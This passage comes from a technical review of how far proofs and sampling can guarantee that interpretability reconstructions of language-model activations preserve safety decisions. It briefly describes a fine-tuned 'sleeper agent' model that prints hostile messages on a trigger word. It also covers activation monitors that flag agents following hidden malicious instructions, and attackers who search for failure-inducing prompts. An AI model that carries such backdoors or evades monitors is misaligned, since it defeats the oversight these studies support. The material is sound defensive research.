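where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the unexplained part is the difference between the rectangles and the true area.

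The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits this difference. For example, if a rectangle's edge is 0.025 from the point where the neuron evaluates the curve, the curve's values at the two points differ by at most 0.05. Adding these limits takes one pass over the neurons and gives a bound that covers all inputs and answers. Yip and colleagues also add a term for neurons whose weights don't quite fit the formula.

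For the model's four main frequencies, the proven upper bounds on the error range from 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The actual error, measured by running every input, was 3% to 5%. The bounds are therefore roughly 11 to 16 times the actual error.

The cause is again cancellation. Rectangles that are too high in one place offset rectangles that are too low in another, and the researchers have no way to account for this without a lot of computation. Gross told Filan that the researchers know which points the network uses, but not why those points work so well.

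Yip and colleagues consider the bound non-vacuous because it is below 100%, but it limits the error in only one step and does not by itself guarantee that the model gives the right answer.

The explanation fitted many other models too. In 100 of 151 trained models, the neurons' input and output frequencies all matched. Of the frequencies checked in these 100 models, counting each model's frequencies separately, 82% had actual errors below 10%. For that 82%, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

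### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives accuracy guarantees for networks with a nonlinear layer. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects and predicts the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and therefore 14,400 possible inputs.

Their method works like the margin certificate, but it compares the original model with an idealised model built from the explanation instead of with the reconstruction. An input passes if the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, exceeds a bound on how far the two models' outputs can differ. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass.

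The idealised model takes little compute to check because it is symmetric. The right answer has the same lead on every input, so one run gives the margin for all 14,400. Most of the work goes into bounding the difference between the two models.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks, all of which were 100% accurate. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but gave a bound of 0% for about half. The average guarantee was 50.4%.

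When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 didn't work as their explanation described. For example, some lacked the symmetry that the proof relied on. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

Wu and colleagues also built a proof from an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but the proof guaranteed 0% for every network. The idealised models had positive margins, but the bounds on how much the real networks differed from them were much larger than those margins.

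The earlier explanation had looked better in ordinary tests, in which researchers changed parts of a network and observed the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network they knew the explanation didn't fit, and the results still supported it. So a strong proof is much better evidence for an explanation than passing these tests. A weak proof is less conclusive, because the explanation may be partly right and the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

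### How far can this go?

Gross told Filan that nearly all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms, which means establishing that the real model is close enough to the idealised one. Checking that the idealised model gives the right answer takes little work. Gross thinks existing interpretability research does badly by this standard, because its explanations give proofs only slightly better than brute force, or bounds only slightly better than vacuous.

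Nonlinear layers are the hardest parts of a model to compress. Multiplying a few matrices together takes a manageable amount of compute, even in a large model. But if there are nonlinearities between the matrices, the proof also has to cover all the ways those nonlinearities might interact, which can take as much compute as running the model on every input.

For these reasons, Gross did not expect compact proofs about unmodified deployed models, beyond trivial savings such as treating almost identical inputs as one case. Better AI systems might find arguments that people have missed, but they can't find a short reason for the noise to cancel if none exists. Gross was more hopeful about models that developers modify to make proofs easier, which would take a lot of difficult work but faced no fundamental obstacle that Gross could see.

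Filan also pointed out that a bound on average performance doesn't rule out rare disasters. Gross replied that the proofs divide inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each, so one can give dangerous cases as much weight as one likes. One can also choose a very broad set of inputs, such as all text up to a certain length, and prove that a second model would never judge the output dangerous. But the bounds might get much worse, and the second model's judgement is only a stand-in for safety.

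For high-stakes uses, Gross would rather prove things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. A language model could write an ordinary program for the task, and the proof would concern only that program. Reconstruction error wouldn't matter, because the proof wouldn't depend on the model's activations. Filan doubted that this would always be possible, since people still do jobs such as landing aircraft and directing air traffic, apparently because no one has written a program that does them well enough.

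## Can a sparse dictionary be turned into a proof about the whole model?

In principle it can, but the resulting bounds for a whole language model are still vacuous. For each of the compact proofs described so far, researchers first had to work out by hand how a small model does one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe et al., June 2026) shows how a trained dictionary of features could replace much of that work. The same method would apply to any model that has such a dictionary. The paper develops a project proposal by Gross and Agrawal (2025), *Measuring Nonlinear Feature Interactions in Sparse Crosscoders*.

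### One list of features for all layers

The dictionary is a crosscoder, a design that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. An SAE rebuilds the activation at one layer. A crosscoder reads the activations at many layers and rebuilds all of them from one shared list of feature strengths, u:

u = σ(W_enc,0 x₀ + W_enc,1 x₁ + … + b_enc)

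x̂_l = W_dec,l u

Here x_l is the activation at layer l and x̂_l is its reconstruction. Manning-Coe and colleagues leave out the decoder's constant vector. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction for every layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that these directions drift substantially from layer to layer.

Sharing one list of features across layers avoids counting the same feature many times. In one illustration, separate SAEs need 13 features to describe three concepts that persist over several layers, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. In an 18-layer model, crosscoders achieved a much lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss.

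The shared list also makes the proof possible. A crosscoder's list stays fixed across layers, so the proof only requires checking that each layer of the model turns x̂_{l−1} into something close to x̂_l. If each layer had its own SAE and its own list, a proof would require showing how one list produces the next.

However, the crosscoder can put information in the list before the model has computed it. Gross and Agrawal give the example of the prompt "The first letter of January is". Until an attention head copies the information across, the activation at "is" has no information about the letter J. The crosscoder can list a J feature at that position anyway, because it also reads the later layers. This leaves out how the information reached that position, and the proof has to count that gap as an error.

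### The error bound grows from layer to layer

Manning-Coe and colleagues work with a simplified model. They ignore the steps that turn tokens into vectors and back, treat each token separately, and measure the loss as the distance between the final activation x_N and a correct answer y. Then

‖x_N − y‖ ≤ ‖x_N − x̂_N‖ + ‖x̂_N − y‖.

The last term measures how well the crosscoder itself does the task, and it can be computed directly from the list u. The other term is the reconstruction error at the final layer. Measuring it on every input would amount to a brute-force proof, so it is bounded instead.

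Let f_l be the function that layer l computes, so that x_l = f_l(x_{l−1}), and suppose the error at the previous layer is at most ε_{l−1}. Adding and subtracting f_l(x̂_{l−1}) gives

x_l − x̂_l = [f_l(x_{l−1}) − f_l(x̂_{l−1})] + [f_l(x̂_{l−1}) − x̂_l].

The first bracket is the old error after it has passed through the layer. Its length is at most K_l · ε_{l−1}, where K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant. The second bracket is new. It compares what the layer does to the reconstruction with what the crosscoder predicts for the next layer, and Manning-Coe and colleagues call its length the feature transition error. If t_l is an upper bound on that length, the error at layer l is at most

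ε_l = K_l · ε_{l−1} + t_l.

The recursion starts from ε₀, the distance between the input vector and its reconstruction, which takes little computation to check. The proof doesn't use the encoder, so the bound holds for any list u, though a badly chosen list makes it weaker.

Suppose that every layer has a constant of 1.5 and a fresh error of 1, and that the input is reconstructed perfectly. The bound is 1 after one layer, 2.5 after two and 4.75 after three. After 12 layers it is

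(1.5¹² − 1) / (1.5 − 1) ≈ 257.

A bound of 257 is useless in the running example, because activations have length 100 and replacing the final activation with zeros would cause an error of only 100. If no layer stretched distances, the total would be 12. With the stretching, the new error each layer adds would have to be below about 0.02 for the total to fit within a margin of 5.

Errors in early layers contribute most of the bound. The fresh error from the first layer grows by a factor of 1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and accounts for a third of the total, while the one from the last layer contributes 1. Removing the fresh errors from the last six layers would only lower the bound from 257 to about 237. The factor of 1.5 is also optimistic for a real transformer, as the results on Lipschitz constants showed.

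### What happens when features share a neuron

The recursion needs a bound on the fresh error that takes less work than running the layer on every reconstruction. Manning-Coe and colleagues get one by comparing the layer with a simpler function, G_l(u), which adds up the effect of each feature on its own:

fresh error ≤ ‖f_l(x̂_{l−1}) − G_l(u)‖ + ‖G_l(u) − x̂_l‖.

The last term compares each feature's separate effect with its direction at the next layer. Each effect depends only on the feature's strength, a single number, so a verifier could tabulate these effects in advance. The other term is the interaction error, the part of the layer's output that depends on features acting together.

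They give an explicit formula for the interaction error in MLP layers. Neuron k in an MLP sums the contribution c_kv from each active feature v, adds a constant bias b_k, and applies ReLU. The neuron's dominant feature, d, is the one with the largest contribution, ignoring sign. The simpler function keeps that feature and drops the others.

The cleanest way to bound the resulting error uses the fact that ReLU never stretches distances: |ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)| ≤ |p − q|. Let p be the neuron's full input and q the input from the dominant feature and the bias alone. Both include c_kd and b_k, so these cancel in the difference, which leaves

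|ReLU(Σ_v c_kv + b_k) − ReLU(c_kd + b_k)| ≤ |Σ_{v≠d} c_kv| ≤ Σ_{v≠d} |c_kv|.

Neuron k adds its output to the activation along a fixed vector w_k. Multiplying by the length of that vector and summing over the neurons gives

interaction error ≤ Σ_k ‖w_k‖ · Σ_{v≠d} |c_kv|.

Each term ‖w_k‖ · |c_kv| is what Manning-Coe and colleagues call the interaction metric between feature v and the dominant feature at neuron k, apart from a scale factor they add to make layers comparable. Like the bounds in earlier compact proofs, this bound can be loose because it ignores cancellation.

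Manning-Coe and colleagues arrive at the same metric, but one inequality in their derivation is wrong. Their bound includes the neuron's bias once for every non-dominant feature. Suppose only two features contribute to a neuron, adding 3 and 1, and the neuron's bias is −1. Its full input is 3 and the dominant feature alone gives 2, so the error is 1. If the layer's output bias is zero, their formula gives a bound of |1 + (−1)| = 0, so a proof that relied on it would be unsound. Read literally, their formula for the separate effects also overcounts, because it includes a positive bias once for every feature instead of once per neuron.

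These slips don't affect the experiments, because the researchers drop the biases when they define the metric. The derivation above doesn't need that step, because the biases cancel.

An extension that keeps several dominant features has a similar gap. It treats ReLU(p + q) as equal to ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), but the sum is only an upper bound. For p = 3 and q = −2, ReLU(p + q) is 1, while the sum is 3. The argument therefore bounds the error in only one direction. The no-stretching property would fix this too.

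The derivation also assumes ReLU, while the language model in the main experiments belongs to the GPT-Neo family. Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation lists GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as the default activation, and so does a configuration file on Hugging Face for the sister model TinyStories-33M. GELU can stretch distances slightly, with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, so the interaction bound would have to be about 13% larger.

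### Training the interactions away

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple stories. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained crosscoders with 1,536 features, about 20 of them active per token, to reconstruct its activations at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers.

In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only 30% of a neuron's input on average, when one adds up the sizes of all the contributions. The interaction bound has to cover the other 70%. To shrink it, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

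λ · (average of |c_kv| over the non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens).

This is close to the interaction metric but leaves out ‖w_k‖, so a neuron that strongly affects the output counts no more than one that barely does. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the language model. It had these effects:

| Penalty | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
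| None | 30% | – |
| Moderate | 60% | Almost none |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

The trade-off looked similar across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The features also stayed about as easy to interpret. When GPT-4o used written explanations to predict which tokens activate a feature, it correctly identified 88% of activating examples for penalised crosscoders and 90% for standard ones.

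The researchers then tested how much of the model's performance the dominant features could preserve alone, by deleting every other contribution at each neuron in the second layer. With λ = 200, the dominant features kept 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with only 10% in the standard crosscoder. This doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough, because different neurons can have different dominant features.

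The 63% is also relative to an imperfect reconstruction. With all the features kept, the crosscoders recovered more than 90% of the loss at the first layer but only 13% at the last. A stronger penalty does more damage than the table shows. At λ = 1,000, the reconstruction loss rose by 20%, but the full reconstruction preserved only half as much of the model's performance in the second layer.

Using the penalty to raise the dominant share from 30% to 80% cuts the rest from 70% to 20%, which would shrink the interaction bound by a factor of 3.5 if the neurons' total input stayed the same. Even if the whole fresh error shrank that much at every layer, the bound of 257 in the example would only fall to about 74. The penalty does not reduce the Lipschitz constants that multiply old errors, and it makes the reconstructions somewhat worse.

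Some models combine features within a neuron. Manning-Coe and colleagues also tried the penalty on a small transformer that does modular addition, whose neurons each need both a sine and a cosine component. Once the dominant feature's share passed 60%, the reconstruction broke down. For a similar network, Yip and colleagues got a useful bound by explaining how the neurons work together instead of trying to separate the features.

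The interaction metric has uses outside proofs. The researchers fine-tuned a TinyStories model as a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until a trigger word makes it print a hostile message repeatedly. The trigger and some of the hostile tokens had unusually strong feature interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. Strong interactions might therefore serve as a warning sign, but measuring them on examples guarantees nothing about other triggers.

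### The missing layers

Manning-Coe and colleagues say their bounds are not vacuous within a single MLP layer. Their evidence is the trade-off curves summarised in the table above, which show that the dominant feature can account for most of a neuron's input. They do not give a certified limit on the layer's error or the model's loss. For the whole model, they say the error terms of current crosscoders are too large for a non-vacuous bound.

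A whole-model proof would also need the attention layers, and here the researchers have only a partial analysis. They first subtract the average activation at each position in the text, then train the crosscoder on what remains. The score that decides how much one token attends to another then splits into four parts:

- The average query with the average key shows how the head spreads its attention by default, for example over the last few tokens.
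- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query is.
- The specific query with the average key usually changes all the scores by a similar amount, so it has little effect after the softmax.
- The specific query with the specific key shows which combinations of features attract attention.

The last part is a sum over pairs of features, with one coefficient per pair that a verifier could compute in advance. In the example the researchers plotted, one pair was much stronger than the others. If that is typical, a short list of pairs might describe a head well. But they have not worked out how to handle the information that the head then copies, and they have no error bound for attention.

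The recursion has a further problem with attention, whose Lipschitz constant is finite only within a bounded region. That region must contain both the real activation and its reconstruction, so a larger error bound requires a larger region and therefore a larger constant, which in turn increases the next error bound. One bound on this constant in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* grows with the square of the region's radius once the radius is large.

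The treatment of layer normalisation is also unfinished. Manning-Coe and colleagues suggest using models that don't have it. Baroni (2025) reports in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with little harm. The prediction loss rose by only 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest. Removing it would take one difficult step out of the proof, but the proof would then need another way to show that the inputs to attention stay within a bounded region.

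### How long the proof would be and what it would cover

Gross and Agrawal estimate that checking the interactions between all pairs of n features takes roughly as much compute as n² runs of the model on a single token, plus a smaller amount for each token in the dataset. For 1,536 features, n² is about 2.4 million, so the proof can take less compute than brute force only on a dataset with more than 2.4 million tokens. TinyStories has 2.1 million stories, so it has far more tokens than that. For a dictionary of 10 million features, like the largest one Ameisen and colleagues used for their 18-layer model, the dataset would need more than 100 trillion tokens. These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors.

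Gross and Agrawal say that accounting for the reconstruction errors takes much more computation than accounting for the features. In the TinyStories experiments, the crosscoder describes a token with about 20 feature strengths, which cover all 17 points in the model. The errors at those points are 17 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 13,000 numbers per token. A proof that stored all of them exactly would lose most of the benefit of the short list of features.

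The choice of dominant features may also make the proof longer. In the formal scheme, each feature's separate effect depends only on its own strength. In the experiments, the researchers picked a new dominant feature for every neuron on every token, a choice that depends on all the active features. They expect that the proof could allow for this but haven't shown how. This may not save much computation, because finding the largest contribution to a neuron requires knowing all the contributions, and their sum is already the neuron's exact input from the reconstruction.

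Gross and Agrawal suggest using the sizes of the errors to find out what is missing. If the reconstruction errors are large, the model's representations may have no simple description as a sum of features. If the errors are small but the proven bounds on them are large, the features probably interact in ways the dictionary doesn't capture, and researchers need to explain those interactions.

A finished proof would still bound the average loss only over a particular dataset, because it relies on a stored list u for every token in that dataset. To cover a new prompt, such as one from an attacker, someone would have to compute and check a new list, and by then they could have run the model. Bounding the average loss on new text from the same source would require a further argument about how well the dataset represents that source.

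## What can sampling prove about how often the error matters?

Sampling can prove, with a stated level of confidence, that the error rarely changes the model's behaviour on inputs from a particular source. It works for models of any size and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or an explanation of the error. But the guarantee allows some failures, and ruling out very rare ones takes an enormous number of tests.

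### The direct test

The simplest method is to compare the outputs from x and x̂ on n inputs, as before, and count the harmful output shifts. In the running example, a shift is harmful if the reconstruction scores below 0 but the real activation scores above 0, because an auditor who trusted the features would then approve unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the inputs are independent draws from the distribution that the guarantee covers, and none of them produces a harmful shift. If the true rate of harmful shifts is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject any rate that makes this chance less than 5%, which leaves

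p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Showing that harmful shifts occur at most once in a million inputs therefore takes about three million clean tests, and even that allows 1,000 of them in a billion uses:

| Tests without a failure | Bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
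| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

One failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If researchers respond by retraining the autoencoder, they need fresh inputs for the next test, because the old ones have influenced the design.

Comparing the original model's outputs with those produced from x̂ is useful mainly when unsafe outputs are hard to recognise. Otherwise, one could check the original model's outputs directly, since the test runs that model anyway. A program can check whether two outputs differ, but it may take an expert to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. If a separate proof showed that the model running on reconstructions is never unsafe, the rate of changed outputs would also be an upper bound on how often the original model is unsafe.

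A million tokens from 1,000 documents are closer to 1,000 independent tests than to a million, because tokens from the same document share its peculiarities. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this problem for activation monitors, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and raise an alarm. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps, it will raise at least one on about 40% of safe tasks.

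Gao also uses the zero-failure formula to work out how much data a monitor's alarm threshold needs. Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent safe cases, and a rate of 10% takes 29. For one web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23, so the monitor got no threshold.

### Combining the error's size with the margin

The direct test has to start again for every new safety question, because each question has its own score. Another approach lets researchers measure the size of the error once and reuse the result. By the margin certificate, a decision cannot change if the error is no longer than r and the margin is greater than K · r. A changed decision therefore requires a long error or a small margin, which gives

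P(changed decision) ≤ P(‖e‖ > r) + P(margin ≤ K · r).

This holds even if long errors and small margins tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their chances.

Suppose K is 1 and researchers fix r at 20 before testing 100,000 independent inputs. They find an error longer than 20 on 10 inputs and a margin of 20 or less on 50. The standard binomial upper limits on the true rates, each with 97.5% confidence, are 0.018% and 0.066%. Adding these limits gives 95% confidence that the error changes at most 0.084% of decisions, or about 840,000 in a billion.

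A larger r makes long errors rarer but requires larger margins, so researchers should use separate data to choose it. Sometimes no value of r works. In the running example, most margins are about 5 and most errors have length 20, so nearly every error is too long at r = 5 and nearly every margin is too small at r = 20.

An auditor who accepts only reconstructions that score below −20, as suggested earlier, avoids small margins, but the long errors might be concentrated among the accepted inputs. If long errors occur on 0.018% of all inputs and the auditor accepts 1% of inputs, the auditor could be wrong on up to 1.8% of the accepted ones.

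### How much depends on the error's direction

The combined certificate allows for the worst direction. Suppose instead that the error has length 20 and points in a uniformly random direction in 1,000 dimensions. It crosses a margin of 5 only if its cosine with the safety direction w is above 5/20 = 0.25. In d dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a cosine above τ with a fixed one is at most

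exp(−τ²d/2) = exp(−31.25) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

(*Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) gives a version that covers both signs and is four times as large.) Integrating the exact density, given in *Local and global expansion in random geometric graphs* (2022), lowers the figure to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With either figure, we would not expect a single failure in a billion uses.

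Now suppose that the cosine is slightly above 0.25 on every input. The error then crosses the margin every time, but its length is still 20, so the usual measures of reconstruction quality are unchanged. The part of the error along w accounts for only about 6% of the error's squared length, or 0.25% of the activation's squared length.

The resulting failure rate therefore depends entirely on the assumption about direction. Sampling couldn't confirm that rate, since doing so would take about 10¹⁴ tests without a failure. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts a large part of the real errors, so these errors are not uniformly random.

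Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analyses an intermediate case, "semi-random" noise, which points in a random direction within a smaller subspace. If that subspace contains w, the chance that an error of length 20 crosses the margin rises steeply as the number of dimensions falls:

| Dimensions available to the error | Chance of crossing the margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100 | 0.6% |
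| 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the model's input and takes a majority vote over many runs. It doesn't assume that the error is random. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. They worked with image classifiers, but the theorem applies to any function, including the one that maps an activation to the model's final decision.

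Let f be that function, with "safe" and "unsafe" as its possible results. The smoothed decision at a point is whichever result f gives more often after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. If f gives "safe" with probability at least p around x̂, where p is above one half, then the smoothed decision is "safe" everywhere within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 2.33 for 99%. If the error is shorter than R, the smoothed decision is the same at x and x̂.

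To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the function whose agreement falls fastest as the centre of the noise moves from x̂ to x. It turns out to have a flat boundary between safe and unsafe, perpendicular to the error. Its probability of "safe" at x is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖e‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as the error is shorter than R. Every other function with the same p does at least as well. Since the proof assumes nothing about f, attention layers cause no special difficulty.

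The drawback is the amount of noise. To cover an error of length 20 with 99% agreement, σ must be 20/2.33 ≈ 8.6. Across 1,000 coordinates, the noise then has a total length of about

8.6 · √1000 ≈ 270,

on an activation of length 100. The original activation would account for only about 12% of the squared length of the noisy one. It seems unlikely that an ordinary language model would still give the same answer 99% of the time.

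Higher agreement allows less noise but takes more runs to establish. If all n runs agree, the best lower limit on p comes from the same zero-failure formula as before. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes around 100,000 runs for one input. Even then, covering an error of length 20 would require noise with a total length of about 160.

Images seem much better suited to smoothing than activations are. In one experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues used noise about 190 times as long as the perturbation they wanted to cover. The smoothed classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of images. They had trained the underlying classifier on noisy images, and they note that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. Activations have no obvious equivalent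 of higher resolution.

Smoothing would not help in the running example. Cohen and colleagues show that for a linear score, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. That distance is 5 here, whatever σ is, so the guarantee does not cover an error of length 20. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer would have to deploy a version that runs the later layers many times on noisy activations and takes a vote.

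In interpretability, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses smoothing to certify which components stay in a circuit when the dataset used to find it changes. The method repeats the search many times, randomly deleting examples from the dataset each time, and keeps the components that appear consistently. The guarantee holds with high confidence for a limited number of changes. For example, deleting each example with probability 90% and requiring more than 95% consistency gives a guarantee against any five insertions, deletions or substitutions.

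The certified circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. But a stable circuit can still be incomplete, because the certificate doesn't limit how much the parts outside the circuit affect the model's output.

### A certificate for real autoencoders

The closest existing result to a sampled guarantee for reconstruction error is Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound on average prediction loss. It adds four quantities:

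- the loss when the model runs on reconstructions
- the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction
- a penalty for inputs that activate features outside a pool collected beforehand
- an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n

Prediction loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens. For Llama-3-8B, this limits the possible change in loss to about 17 bits per token.

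They tested 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens at layer 30 of that model. In bits per token, the bound was

6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 ≈ 7.9.

The bound is not vacuous, since a uniform guess has a loss of 17.0. But bounding the original model's loss directly, without the autoencoder, gives 5.5. Much of the gap is there because the certificate includes the damage from reconstruction twice. The loss of 6.21 is already 0.92 higher than the original model's 5.29, and the bound adds another 0.92.

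At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the certificate would guarantee nothing even with unlimited data. At layer 4, the model running on reconstructions predicted the same most likely next token as the original model less than 1% of the time. The test setup may be partly responsible, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active features in an autoencoder designed to use 192.

Even the good result at layer 30 doesn't rule out rare, severe failures. An average change of 0.92 bits could come from the maximum change of 17 bits on about 5% of sequences and no change on the rest. A safety argument that depends on a failure rate of one in a million would require counting failures directly.

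### When the inputs change

A sampled guarantee covers only the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose three million tests without a failure have bounded the failure rate at one in a million, but 1% of deployment inputs come from a new source. The tests provide no information about that 1%, so the error could be harmful on all of it. The bound for deployment rises to about 1%, or 10 million failures in a billion uses.

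Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal recomputed their certificates on corrupted text, keeping the original feature pools. The bounds remained non-vacuous when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but became vacuous on sequences of entirely random tokens. They could detect this because they had samples of the new inputs, whereas a certificate computed once on ordinary text would have stayed the same.

Less extreme changes can matter too. In one of Gao's experiments, a monitor checked an AI agent for signs that it would follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. Gao set the threshold using 100 independent cases, which certified a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9%. On the test set, which used the same agent and threshold but different user tasks, the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been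 only about 0.2%.

One response is to keep adjusting the threshold during deployment. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) compares methods for doing this, using a classifier of unsafe prompts that the researchers trained on ordinary prompts and also tested on adversarial rewrites. A standard method, adaptive conformal inference, requires the correct label after every prediction, and human labels are expensive. For reconstruction error, the label is whether the decision changed, and checking that takes only a second run of the model.

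Attackers are a harder problem because they choose inputs for their effect. If one prompt in a million causes a harmful shift, an attacker who tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a deliberate search could be much faster. The original guarantee still holds for ordinary users, but the attacker can then reuse the same prompt every time, which brings the failure rate for this attacker close to 100%.

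### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are rare because the model produces them only occasionally, even on the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only the model's most likely response, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. A test that samples one response per prompt can bound the overall failure rate, but it may badly underestimate the risk from someone who keeps repeating a request.

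Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the altered one. It would probably never appear in 500 samples from the original model, but would appear about 100 times in 500 from the altered one. Each appearance would have a weight of 1/2,000, so the weights would add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 samples gives the original probability of 1 in 10,000.

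In tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Applying it to reconstruction error would require a way to generate cases where x and x̂ lead to different decisions, with known probabilities. The estimate could also be far too low if the altered model rarely produced a kind of failure that the original produces. An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to another wording, since ordinary rephrasing changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

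Sampled results can also be extrapolated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a bad output for each test prompt, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and use it to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse tests.

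These forecasts can extend up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test data, but they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the curve continues to hold. In their tests of the worst prompt, Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk 34% of the time, whereas a valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

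## Can unexplained parts be assumed to act like noise?

Unexplained parts can often be assumed to act like noise in an estimate, but not in a guarantee. In the Max-of-4 proofs, the small leftovers in the model's weights mostly cancelled out, yet the shortest proofs had to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, thinks this problem makes proofs about large networks unworkable. According to its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to cover every way a network's parts might interact, even those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that a pattern is absent is usually very hard.

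The center's alternative is to calculate a best guess from the weights. Researchers treat anything they can't explain as unrelated to everything else, and revise the guess if someone finds a connection. For example, one can guess how often 0 appears among the digits of π by treating the digits as random, which gives one in ten. The center has called such calculations heuristic explanations or heuristic arguments, and now mostly calls them mechanistic estimates. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that these estimates can be short even when no short proof exists, because they don't have to be certain.

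### The presumption of independence

The approach rests on a default rule that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. Without any information about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y].

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ are fair coin flips, and a circuit outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each condition holds with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both conditions depend on x₂ and the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three flips are 1. Someone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate.

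The rule can also overestimate. For another three-input circuit, Christiano and colleagues get an estimate of 30/64, but the true value is 2/8.

### How errors add up

The same rule stops errors from piling up as they do in a worst-case bound. Suppose reconstruction errors at 12 layers each shift the safety score by 1, and each is equally likely to push it up or down. Let sᵢ be the shift from layer i. The average square of the total shift is

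E[(s₁ + … + s₁₂)²] = Σ E[sᵢ²] + Σ_{i≠j} E[sᵢsⱼ].

The first sum is 12. The second has 132 terms, each of which could be as large as 1, so a worst-case proof has to allow for the two sums adding up to 144, which gives a total shift of √144 = 12. The presumption of independence instead sets every term in the second sum to E[sᵢ] · E[sⱼ] = 0. That leaves 12, so the typical total shift is √12 ≈ 3.5.

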